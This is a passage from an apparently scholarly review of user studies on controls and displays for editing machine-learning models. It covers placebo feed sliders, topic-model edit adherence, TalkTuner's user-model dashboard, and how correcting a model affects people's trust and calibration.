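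Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the plain chatbot, the dashboard, and the dashboard with controls. They thought aloud while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The researchers checked the readings against the age, gender and education that participants had stated for themselves. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time, well below their accuracy on synthetic conversations. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), although the sample was small.

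A reading could be wrong about the user and still be informative about the chatbot. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so he could see both the mistaken reading and the advice that matched it. In the neural transparency studies, by contrast, a gap between score and rating could mean that either was wrong.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. When one set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Ten people linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot had modelled them, but discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male and said it "made me sad". Losing trust was a sensible response to what she had found, so trust alone is a poor measure of the interface's success.

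Participants strongly wanted to keep seeing the readings (6.11 out of 7) and using the controls (6.00). In the questionnaire, Chen and colleagues also asked whether the answers had changed as participants expected, but only after participants had seen the new answers, when it is easy to believe one had expected them. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict an answer before changing a setting, so the study shows that people could find biases with the dashboard, but not that they could predict what the chatbot would do.

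## Can users tell a working control from one that does nothing?

TalkTuner's controls changed the chatbot's answers, but people can also feel in control when their input has no effect. A placebo control is one that users believe works but that changes nothing, or changes things at random. If people are as happy with a placebo control as with a working one, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an edit had any effect.

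### The popularity slider

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". The working version filtered posts by how popular they were, and the placebo version showed posts at random. The team ran one study with interviews and another online. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. Compared with no slider, the placebo raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

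When the feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, whether the slider was real or random. They also easily found reasons why unexpected posts fitted the setting. For instance, someone who asked for popular posts and got an obscure one might decide that they had misunderstood "popular". In a tool for editing models, a user who reasons like this will probably try another edit instead of suspecting the tool. The HILL user who was "obviously doing something wrong" may have been in this position.

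Feed settings are hard to check because users don't see the posts that a setting has removed. Vaccaro told Baxt, for a UC San Diego profile, that some people like a friend's post and then hide it, hoping to support the friend without getting more posts of that kind. Nobody outside the company can test whether this works, because they can't run two copies of the same feed and change only one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a proposed design that would help by highlighting the items that a changed setting will add to or remove from the feed.

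### Did the placebo effect hold up?

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, later gave several other possible explanations for the original result in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They point out that the first slider was always on, so even people who never touched it saw a filtered feed. The random version might also have improved the feed by showing more varied posts, in which case it was not a true placebo.

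The new slider was off by default, and the feed showed posts in chronological order until someone used the slider. Each of its seven positions then showed a seventh of the threads, grouped by number of likes. The placebo version shuffled the threads before dividing them, so each position showed a random seventh.

Hsu and colleagues tested four explanations for the placebo effect. People might judge the feed more kindly because they expect a slider to improve it. They might enjoy clicking, value having a control even if they never use it, or prefer posts in random order. The researchers assigned 762 people, from a panel designed to represent US adults, to one of five versions.

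| Version of the feed | People | Used the control | What it helped to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time order, no control | 66 | – | Baseline |
| Random order, no control | 66 | – | Whether people prefer a random feed |
| Working slider | 254 | 80 | Expectations, and having a control without using it |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 | The same, with a control that did not work |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 43 | Whether clicking is satisfying in itself |

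Participants browsed for 60 seconds, then rated their satisfaction and how much control they felt they had. Satisfaction differed most between the group with a working slider and the group with a random feed and no control, but only by an estimated 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than a third of the people with a working slider used it. But even if they accounted for the whole difference, that would be about 0.4 points each, less than half the original effect.

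Any placebo effect is therefore probably much smaller than first reported, and the results are also compatible with no effect. People who used the placebo slider were slightly more likely to feel in control (an estimated 12%, against 8%), and people who felt in control tended to be more satisfied. People who had a slider but ignored it were no more satisfied than those without one, and neither the swap button nor the random order made a practical difference.

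This pattern fits the idea that expectations cause the effect, but the evidence is indirect. Hsu and colleagues did not measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. They assigned the sliders at random, but people chose whether to use one, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

The team also looked at 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, some of whom had an always-on slider like the one in the original study. About 60% of those with a slider used it, but the effect on satisfaction was still small. One remaining explanation is that the original study showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, which would have been useful even if the slider chose them at random. In the later study, people could find new posts by scrolling.

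Research also suggests that offering control does not reliably improve how people feel. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless the choice really improved their chances. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that letting people appeal content moderation decisions did not make the system seem fairer or more trustworthy.

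People may fail to recognise a placebo even when its effect is small. Hsu and colleagues asked users about satisfaction and control, but not whether the slider had done what it promised. The placebo slider increased the feeling of control about as much as the working one did, so those ratings could not be used to tell the two apart. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* also cites a study in which users could adjust the diversity of their feed, but the diversity they perceived did not correlate with its actual diversity.

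### Controls that work imperfectly

Most controls in model-editing tools do something, but they may not do everything the user asked, or the effect may not last. Northeastern University (2026) reports that the effect of TikTok's "Not interested" button can be short-lived, so a user who checked the feed right after pressing it could wrongly conclude that the change would last.

*Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020) studies imperfect controls in topic models. A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without labelled examples and represents each theme as a ranked list of words. Users can edit the model by, for example, adding, removing or reordering words, or merging two themes.

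Renner measured three properties of an update. Adherence is how closely the updated model does what the edit asked. For a word that the user moves up or down the list,

adherence = places moved ÷ places requested

If a user drags a word from eighth place to second and it ends up fifth, it has moved three of the six places requested, so adherence is 0.5. Adherence is negative if the word moves the wrong way. When a user supplies words for a new topic, adherence is the share of those words that appear in the topic.

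Stability is how little the rest of the model changes after an edit. Renner measured its opposite, instability, as the average share of the top 20 words that an update replaced in topics the user had not edited. An update that replaced two of the 20 words in each unedited topic would score 0.10. Some of these replacements may come from chance in the update rather than from the edit. The third property, update speed, is how long the user waits for the new model.

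#### Three ways to handle an edit

Renner compared three approaches, called info-gibbs, const-gibbs and info-vb. In each, the words that occur most often in a topic rank highest in its list. When a user makes an edit, the program erases what the model had learned about the affected words, adds the user's information and runs a short update.

Suppose a user adds "refund" to a topic about cancelled flights. The word occurs 60 times in the collection, and the model has assigned 20 of those occurrences to this topic. The topic's top word, "cancelled", has 500 occurrences assigned to it.

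Info-gibbs clears the other 40 assignments and gives "refund" 480 imaginary occurrences in the topic, which brings it level with "cancelled". It then goes through the collection several times, assigning each word to a topic partly at random, a method called Gibbs sampling. EluciDebug's imaginary occurrences worked in much the same way.

Const-gibbs also clears the 40 assignments and uses Gibbs sampling, but it heavily penalises assigning "refund" to any other topic instead of adding imaginary occurrences. All 60 occurrences may then end up in the right topic, but 60 is far below 500, so the word may not get near the top of the list. This probably explains why adherence for added words averaged only 0.62 with const-gibbs, compared with 0.99 with info-gibbs and 0.96 with info-vb.

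Info-vb also adds imaginary occurrences, but it uses variational inference instead of Gibbs sampling. It divides each occurrence among the topics in proportion to their probabilities, whereas Gibbs sampling assigns each occurrence to one topic at random.

#### What people noticed

Renner asked 100 people to organise 9,178 complaints that passengers had tweeted at US airlines, as if preparing a blog post. Each person used one of the three approaches, through the same interface. The results cover 95 of the people.

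| Average result | Info-gibbs | Const-gibbs | Info-vb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured adherence (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Perceived adherence (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Measured instability (0 is none) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Perceived instability (out of 7) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Update time | 15.2 seconds | 19.3 seconds | 20.4 seconds |

People noticed poor adherence, and the const-gibbs group rated adherence significantly lower. But the groups did not differ significantly in perceived instability, even though info-vb was four times as stable as the others. The interface may be partly responsible, because it showed the full word list for only one topic at a time and just three words for each of the others, so many of the unrequested changes were hidden.

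Users were better at spotting failures they could easily check. With const-gibbs, adherence for reordered words averaged 0.06, and people rated this edit 2.9 out of 7 for doing what they had asked, compared with 4.9 and 5.2 in the other groups. When they created a topic with const-gibbs, only about half of their words appeared in it, yet they rated this edit 6.1, about the same as people did in the groups where all the words appeared. Renner suggests that a good enough topic is hard to tell from a perfect one. But people rarely created topics, so the study could have missed a difference.

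The most common complaints were slow updates, mentioned by 42 of the 95 participants, and lack of control, mentioned by 21. Only two said they disliked instability, and two others said they liked it. One person added a word, saw a word list change and "thought that was cool". Another removed a word, saw it in a later topic and wrote, "bad ML!" The const-gibbs group spent the least time on the task, perhaps because some of them gave up when their edits did not work.

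At the end, 98% of participants thought they had improved their model. A standard measure of quality, which checks whether a topic's top words tend to occur together in Wikipedia, rose for only 42%. The measure ignores the documents in each topic and works poorly on the vocabulary of tweets, so many people may have improved their models in ways it missed. But when nearly everyone reports an improvement, the reports can't help a designer tell successful edits from unsuccessful ones.

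In an earlier study, Renner interviewed 12 people who used a similar tool without a before-and-after display. Four said the most frustrating problem was keeping track of what had changed. One had to read through all the words to see whether an edit had worked. As in the feed study, people with little confidence blamed themselves when an edit had not worked. Renner recommends a visible history of the model, an undo function and a way to freeze topics users are happy with. *PILOT* (2025), a small study of tools for shaping social media feeds, also found that people's experiences depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could predict an action's effect and then see it.

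### Testing a display against a sham

A before-and-after display could itself be a placebo, making people feel informed without telling them anything true about their edit. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) show that a description alone can affect people's judgements. They told some participants that a system would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, but no such system existed.

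In the first experiment, all participants solved the same 20 puzzles in random order. One group was told they would get no help. Another was told that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third was told that an AI would judge their stress through a webcam. The analysis covered 255 people.

The second group could have checked what they had been told, but they were still much more likely than the first to think the puzzles had adapted to their performance, averaging 23.5 on a scale from 5 to 35, against 17.4. They also rated their own performance more highly, although the two groups solved almost the same share of puzzles (71.1% and 70.6%). The webcam group did not rate their performance significantly higher than the first group did.

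Checking might not have helped much anyway. People tend to fail on hard puzzles, and the next puzzle in a random order will usually be easier, so the sequence would often have looked as if it were adapting. Users of model-editing tools face the same problem. They usually make an edit after seeing a bad output, and the next output will often be better even if the edit did nothing.

In a second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, but solved 61% either way. They still rated their performance with the AI more highly afterwards. The difference was about 1.4 points out of 7, averaged over the ratings before and after the puzzles. Part of that difference may reflect low expectations of the version without help. But the effect was far larger than the one Hsu and colleagues found, so a researcher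 testing a new display can't assume that a placebo effect will be negligible.

Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham with nothing, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham with the real system. Their search of a major computing library found only four placebo-controlled studies of interfaces.

To test a before-and-after display this way, a researcher would need three groups of people making the same kinds of edit. One group would see no display, one would see the real display, and one would see an equally convincing sham that did not show the effect of their edits.

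| Real display | Possible sham |
|---|---|
| Text diff for a steering slider | A diff between two unsteered drafts from different seeds |
| Maps of the latent space | An "after" map from a network retrained without the user's edit |
| Accuracy cue | The change in accuracy from another person's edit |

Participants should not know which display they have, and the sham should not have useful effects of its own. The original popularity slider may have failed the second requirement by revealing new posts. Steering a model in a random direction would also be a poor sham because it can noticeably change the text.

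Suppose average satisfaction is 4.8 out of 7 without a display, 5.8 with a sham display and 5.9 with a real one. A study without the sham group would show a gain of 1.1 points from the display, although only 0.1 came from the information in it. The sunburst chart's high helpfulness ratings came from a study with no sham chart, so they could partly reflect the presence of a chart rather than the information in it.

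Users' satisfaction can mislead researchers even when a study has a sham group. A truthful display will sometimes show that an edit failed or did harm, and users may like it less than a sham that always shows a pleasing change. Researchers therefore also need to ask users a question with a right answer. For example, the tool could secretly discard half of the edits and ask users after each edit whether it had changed the model. Suppose people with the real display answer "yes" for 85% of the working edits and 20% of the discarded ones, while people with the sham answer "yes" for 60% of both. Only the real display has helped users tell working edits from discarded ones. Mohanty and colleagues asked a similar question in their face-recognition study.

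A test like this requires deceiving participants, so the researcher has to explain the deception to them afterwards. Kosch and colleagues did so and let participants withdraw their data.

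## Does giving corrections make people trust a model more or less?

In several experiments on trust, participants corrected a model that never learned from their corrections. This design lets researchers isolate the effect of giving corrections. If the model improved, participants might trust it more simply because it was better.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the model is, so higher trust is not always better. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and users think it is right 70% of the time. An interface that raises their estimate to 78% improves their calibration, but one that raises it to 95% makes it worse. If the model were right only 60% of the time, a good interface would lower their estimate from 70%.

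### Eighteen errors in ninety images

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) told 153 people that an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces in a set of photographs. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand so they could decide where the errors would be. Some boxes surrounded things that were not faces, and some faces had no box.

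Participants went through three rounds of 30 images and judged whether the system had got each one right. About half of them also had to fix every error by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. The other participants heard only that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

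The number of errors rose, fell or stayed level from round to round, but everyone saw 18 in total.

| Accuracy | Errors in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Falling | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections reported less trust in the system and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when accuracy rose and to lower it otherwise, because earlier research on teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader ignores it.

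Participants noticed the trend. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change most positively, followed by those who saw it stay level, then those who saw it fall. But the trend had no significant effect on trust.

Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system "correctly uses the information I enter" than those who saw it stay level. The system had not used anything they entered, so they were mistaking a change that followed their edits for an effect of those edits. The interface did little to help them tell the difference. During the pause, they saw a message that the system was updating, but no screen showed what had changed, and each round used new photographs, so they could not compare two versions of the system on the same image.

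Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, so the correct estimate of the system's accuracy over the whole session was 80% in every group. The researchers later described the people who made corrections as underestimating the system, which would mean that correcting made them less calibrated. The trust ratings are harder to judge because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80%.

The researchers think this happens because fixing errors makes them easier to notice and remember. Suppose someone spends 3 seconds on each correct image, 5 seconds on an error they only have to mark, and 15 seconds on an error they have to fix. The 18 errors take up 29% of the session if the person only marks them and 56% if the person fixes them. Someone who judges the system by what they remember doing will then think it made more mistakes when they had to fix them. They may also judge those mistakes harshly.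 *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

The face experiment did not test people's memory of the errors, so other explanations remain possible. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants may have found giving corrections a nuisance. There is some evidence that control can be a burden. In a 2026 study of 64 people, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues found that those who could adjust how a tool generated its explanations reported the most mental demand and frustration, and understood the model no better than the others. The study did not measure trust.

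A third possibility is that the people who made corrections were disappointed. Only they had heard that the system would learn, and they then watched it keep making mistakes.

### Corrections without the promise

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested the effect of correcting a system separately from the effect of being told that it would update. In the first of three experiments, people again judged face detections, with some fixing the errors and others only marking them. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would update between rounds.

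The other two experiments used a task with more room for opinion. Participants read passages from history or computer science textbooks. For each passage, they saw which subject a classifier had chosen and the five words that contributed most to that choice. One group reviewed these outputs without giving feedback. A second corrected the subject and rated how relevant the words were. A third also revised the list of words and could put them in order of importance. The second and third groups were told that the classifier would learn from their feedback, but it never did. The third experiment repeated the second with students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had affected the results.

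| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Estimated accuracy over three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
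| Real accuracy | Steady at 80% | Steady at 80% | Steady at 80% |

In the face experiment, promising an update made no significant difference to any measure, which counts against disappointment as the explanation. The researchers see this as support for error salience. But the only significant effect of fixing errors, and a barely significant one, was that people had a more negative view of how the system had changed over the session. In 2020, correcting had affected the other two measures but not this one. In their abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That claim fits the 2020 results better than the new ones.

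The new experiment does not refute the old one either. If correcting reduced trust by as much as it seemed to in 2020, a study of 107 people would detect the effect only a little over 60% of the time. The two experiments are also not independent, because two of the four groups in the later one are people from the earlier one.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the face and text tasks to subjectivity. A face is either there or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage. Choosing words may therefore feel to them more like teaching the system to think as they do than like correcting its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this directly and that the tasks differed in other ways. For instance, only the text classifier explained its choices.

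The tasks also differed in when people could do extra work. The face task required it only when the system was wrong, while the text task let people revise the words for any passage, including the four in five that the classifier had got right. If extra work makes an output more memorable, people in the text task would have remembered the correct answers better too. Error salience could then explain both results without any role for subjectivity. A study could test this by having people in the face task redraw the correct boxes as well as the wrong ones.

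In all three experiments, people saw a trend in the system's accuracy that did not exist. With text, even those who gave the system no feedback thought it had improved. But someone can be wrong about the trend and still end up with a better estimate of the accuracy. For example, if a system is always 80% accurate and a person estimates 65%, then 72%, then 79%, their last estimate is the closest even though the system never improved.

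### When feedback raised trust

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine they were sorting their boss's email into hockey and baseball, the same topics EluciDebug used. They ran two experiments, with 180 participants each, that differed only in the quality of the classifier. The weak one was trained on 16 emails and the strong one on 200.

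Each participant reviewed the classifier's predictions for 20 emails. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three most influential words in each email. A third of the participants gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third supplied three words for each email that the classifier should use.

The researchers told people who gave feedback that it would take effect after the twentieth email, but showed no predictions after that point, so nobody saw the classifier change.

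With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, while explanations lowered trust and increased frustration. People who saw explanations but could not respond to them had the worst experience. The explanations made it obvious that many of the highlighted words were poor clues.

Trust rose among people who supplied words, even though they rated the classifier's ability to tell the two sports apart lower than people who gave no feedback did. The question about trust was whether they *would* trust the classifier to sort their boss's emails, and 76% of them expected it to do better on the next set, so they may have answered based on how well they hoped it would work later.

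That hope was reasonable. After the study, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the classifier and measured the result.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy with participants' labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy with participants' words | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Average trust (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Average expected change (above 4 means better) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

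People trusted the strong classifier more, as they should have. But they expected it to improve about as much as the weak one, even though it had far less room to improve. Even among people who had given the weak classifier no feedback, 47% expected it to get better. One explained that "these programs get better as they function".

Explanations did more than feedback to match people's judgements to the classifier's quality. They lowered trust in the weak classifier but did not generally lower trust in the strong one, and people who saw them were more likely to call the strong one good enough. Feedback did not raise trust in the strong classifier, and when the researchers asked for words as feedback without showing an explanation, people trusted it less than when they neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation.

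### Forecasts that people can adjust

Another way to give people control is to let them change a model's answers but not the model itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or rely on their own. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average and that they would earn more for accurate predictions.

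| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

With a limit of 2 percentiles, people could reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to 15.5, even if they always adjusted in the right direction. Yet the option to adjust by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust by up to 10. In that respect it resembles a placebo setting, although people's adjustments did take effect.

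In these two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that being able to adjust the forecasts made people more willing to use the model, but they found no notable differences between the groups' stated confidence in it. A questionnaire alone would therefore not have revealed the effect.

In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use them unchanged. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. One reason may be that the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate they might be.

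Relying on the model was the better choice. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for people who could adjust it by up to 10. But everyone had the same model, so these studies cannot show whether people would also accept an adjustable model that was worse than their own judgement. There is some reason to worry that they would, because people seem readier to accept almost any forecast if they can change it a little. In a supplementary study, allowing small adjustments raised the share of people who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

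*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found much the same effect with forecasts of bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's forecasts slightly, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could not. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each feature, much like the curves in GAM Changer. The charts made no significant difference to their choice, perhaps because they saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

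*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the test-score task to examine whether people adjust the right forecasts. Participants who could adjust the forecasts rated their confidence in their final answers at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those who could not, but their adjustments made the answers less accurate. They were less likely to adjust forecasts with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy that might have lowered their confidence.

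Findings about correcting a model's outputs may not carry over to tools that edit the model itself. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports an experiment in which letting people change an algorithm's results made them more willing to use it, but letting them influence its design had only a limited effect.

### Why the results differ

| | Faces (2020) | Emails, weak classifier | Test scores |
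|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outputs shown | 80% correct | 75% correct | Off by 17.5 percentiles on average |
| Did people have to give feedback? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where the work fell | On errors | On every email | On forecasts they chose to adjust |
| When they expected an effect | In the next round | After the session | Immediately |
| What the researchers measured | Opinion of the system's performance | Willingness to trust it with future emails | Use of the model for paid forecasts |
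| Result | Trust fell | Trust rose | Use rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that compulsory feedback may affect trust differently from optional feedback. This could help explain why the test-score studies had more positive results, but not why the face and email experiments disagree, since feedback was compulsory in both. Output quality was also similar in the two experiments.

The face and email experiments had more similar results than their headline findings suggest. In both, the most detailed kind of feedback lowered people's opinion of the model's accuracy. The results for trust differed, and the questions participants answered matter for interpreting that difference. In the face experiment, they rated whether the system "performs reliably" and whether its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's. Both questions were about performance they had already seen. In the email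 experiment, they answered questions about future use, when they expected their feedback to have taken effect.

The timing of the promised update may have contributed to the difference. People in the face experiment had seen the system make mistakes after each of two supposed updates. People in the email experiment rated the classifier before its first update, so they had not yet seen it make mistakes after an update. The 2026 face experiment does not settle this, because it compared a promise of immediate updates with no promise, rather than with a promise of later updates. Running the email experiment for a second round, with the same classifier and the same mistakes, would show whether the extra trust lasted.

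None of these experiments showed people a real change that their corrections had made to a model. In studies of visible improvement, people only watched the improvement happen. In *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 452 people received forecasting advice from a person or an algorithm. They relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors, but not if they also saw it improve. In the experiments in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025), which involved 905 people, the preference for humans over AI shrank when both got better over time.

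In the 2020 face experiment, by contrast, people noticed the improvement but did not report significantly more trust. They may have been judging the whole session, in which the improving system made as many errors as the others. If so, their trust matched the system's accuracy over the session but not its accuracy at the end, when it was right 90% of the time.

A before-and-after display could direct attention to that latest form, but it could also raise trust in a model that hasn't improved, as the sunburst chart may have done. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to let people correct a model that actually learns from their corrections, include some updates that make it worse, and ask them to estimate its accuracy after each update. A good display should lower the estimates after bad updates as reliably as it raises them after good ones.
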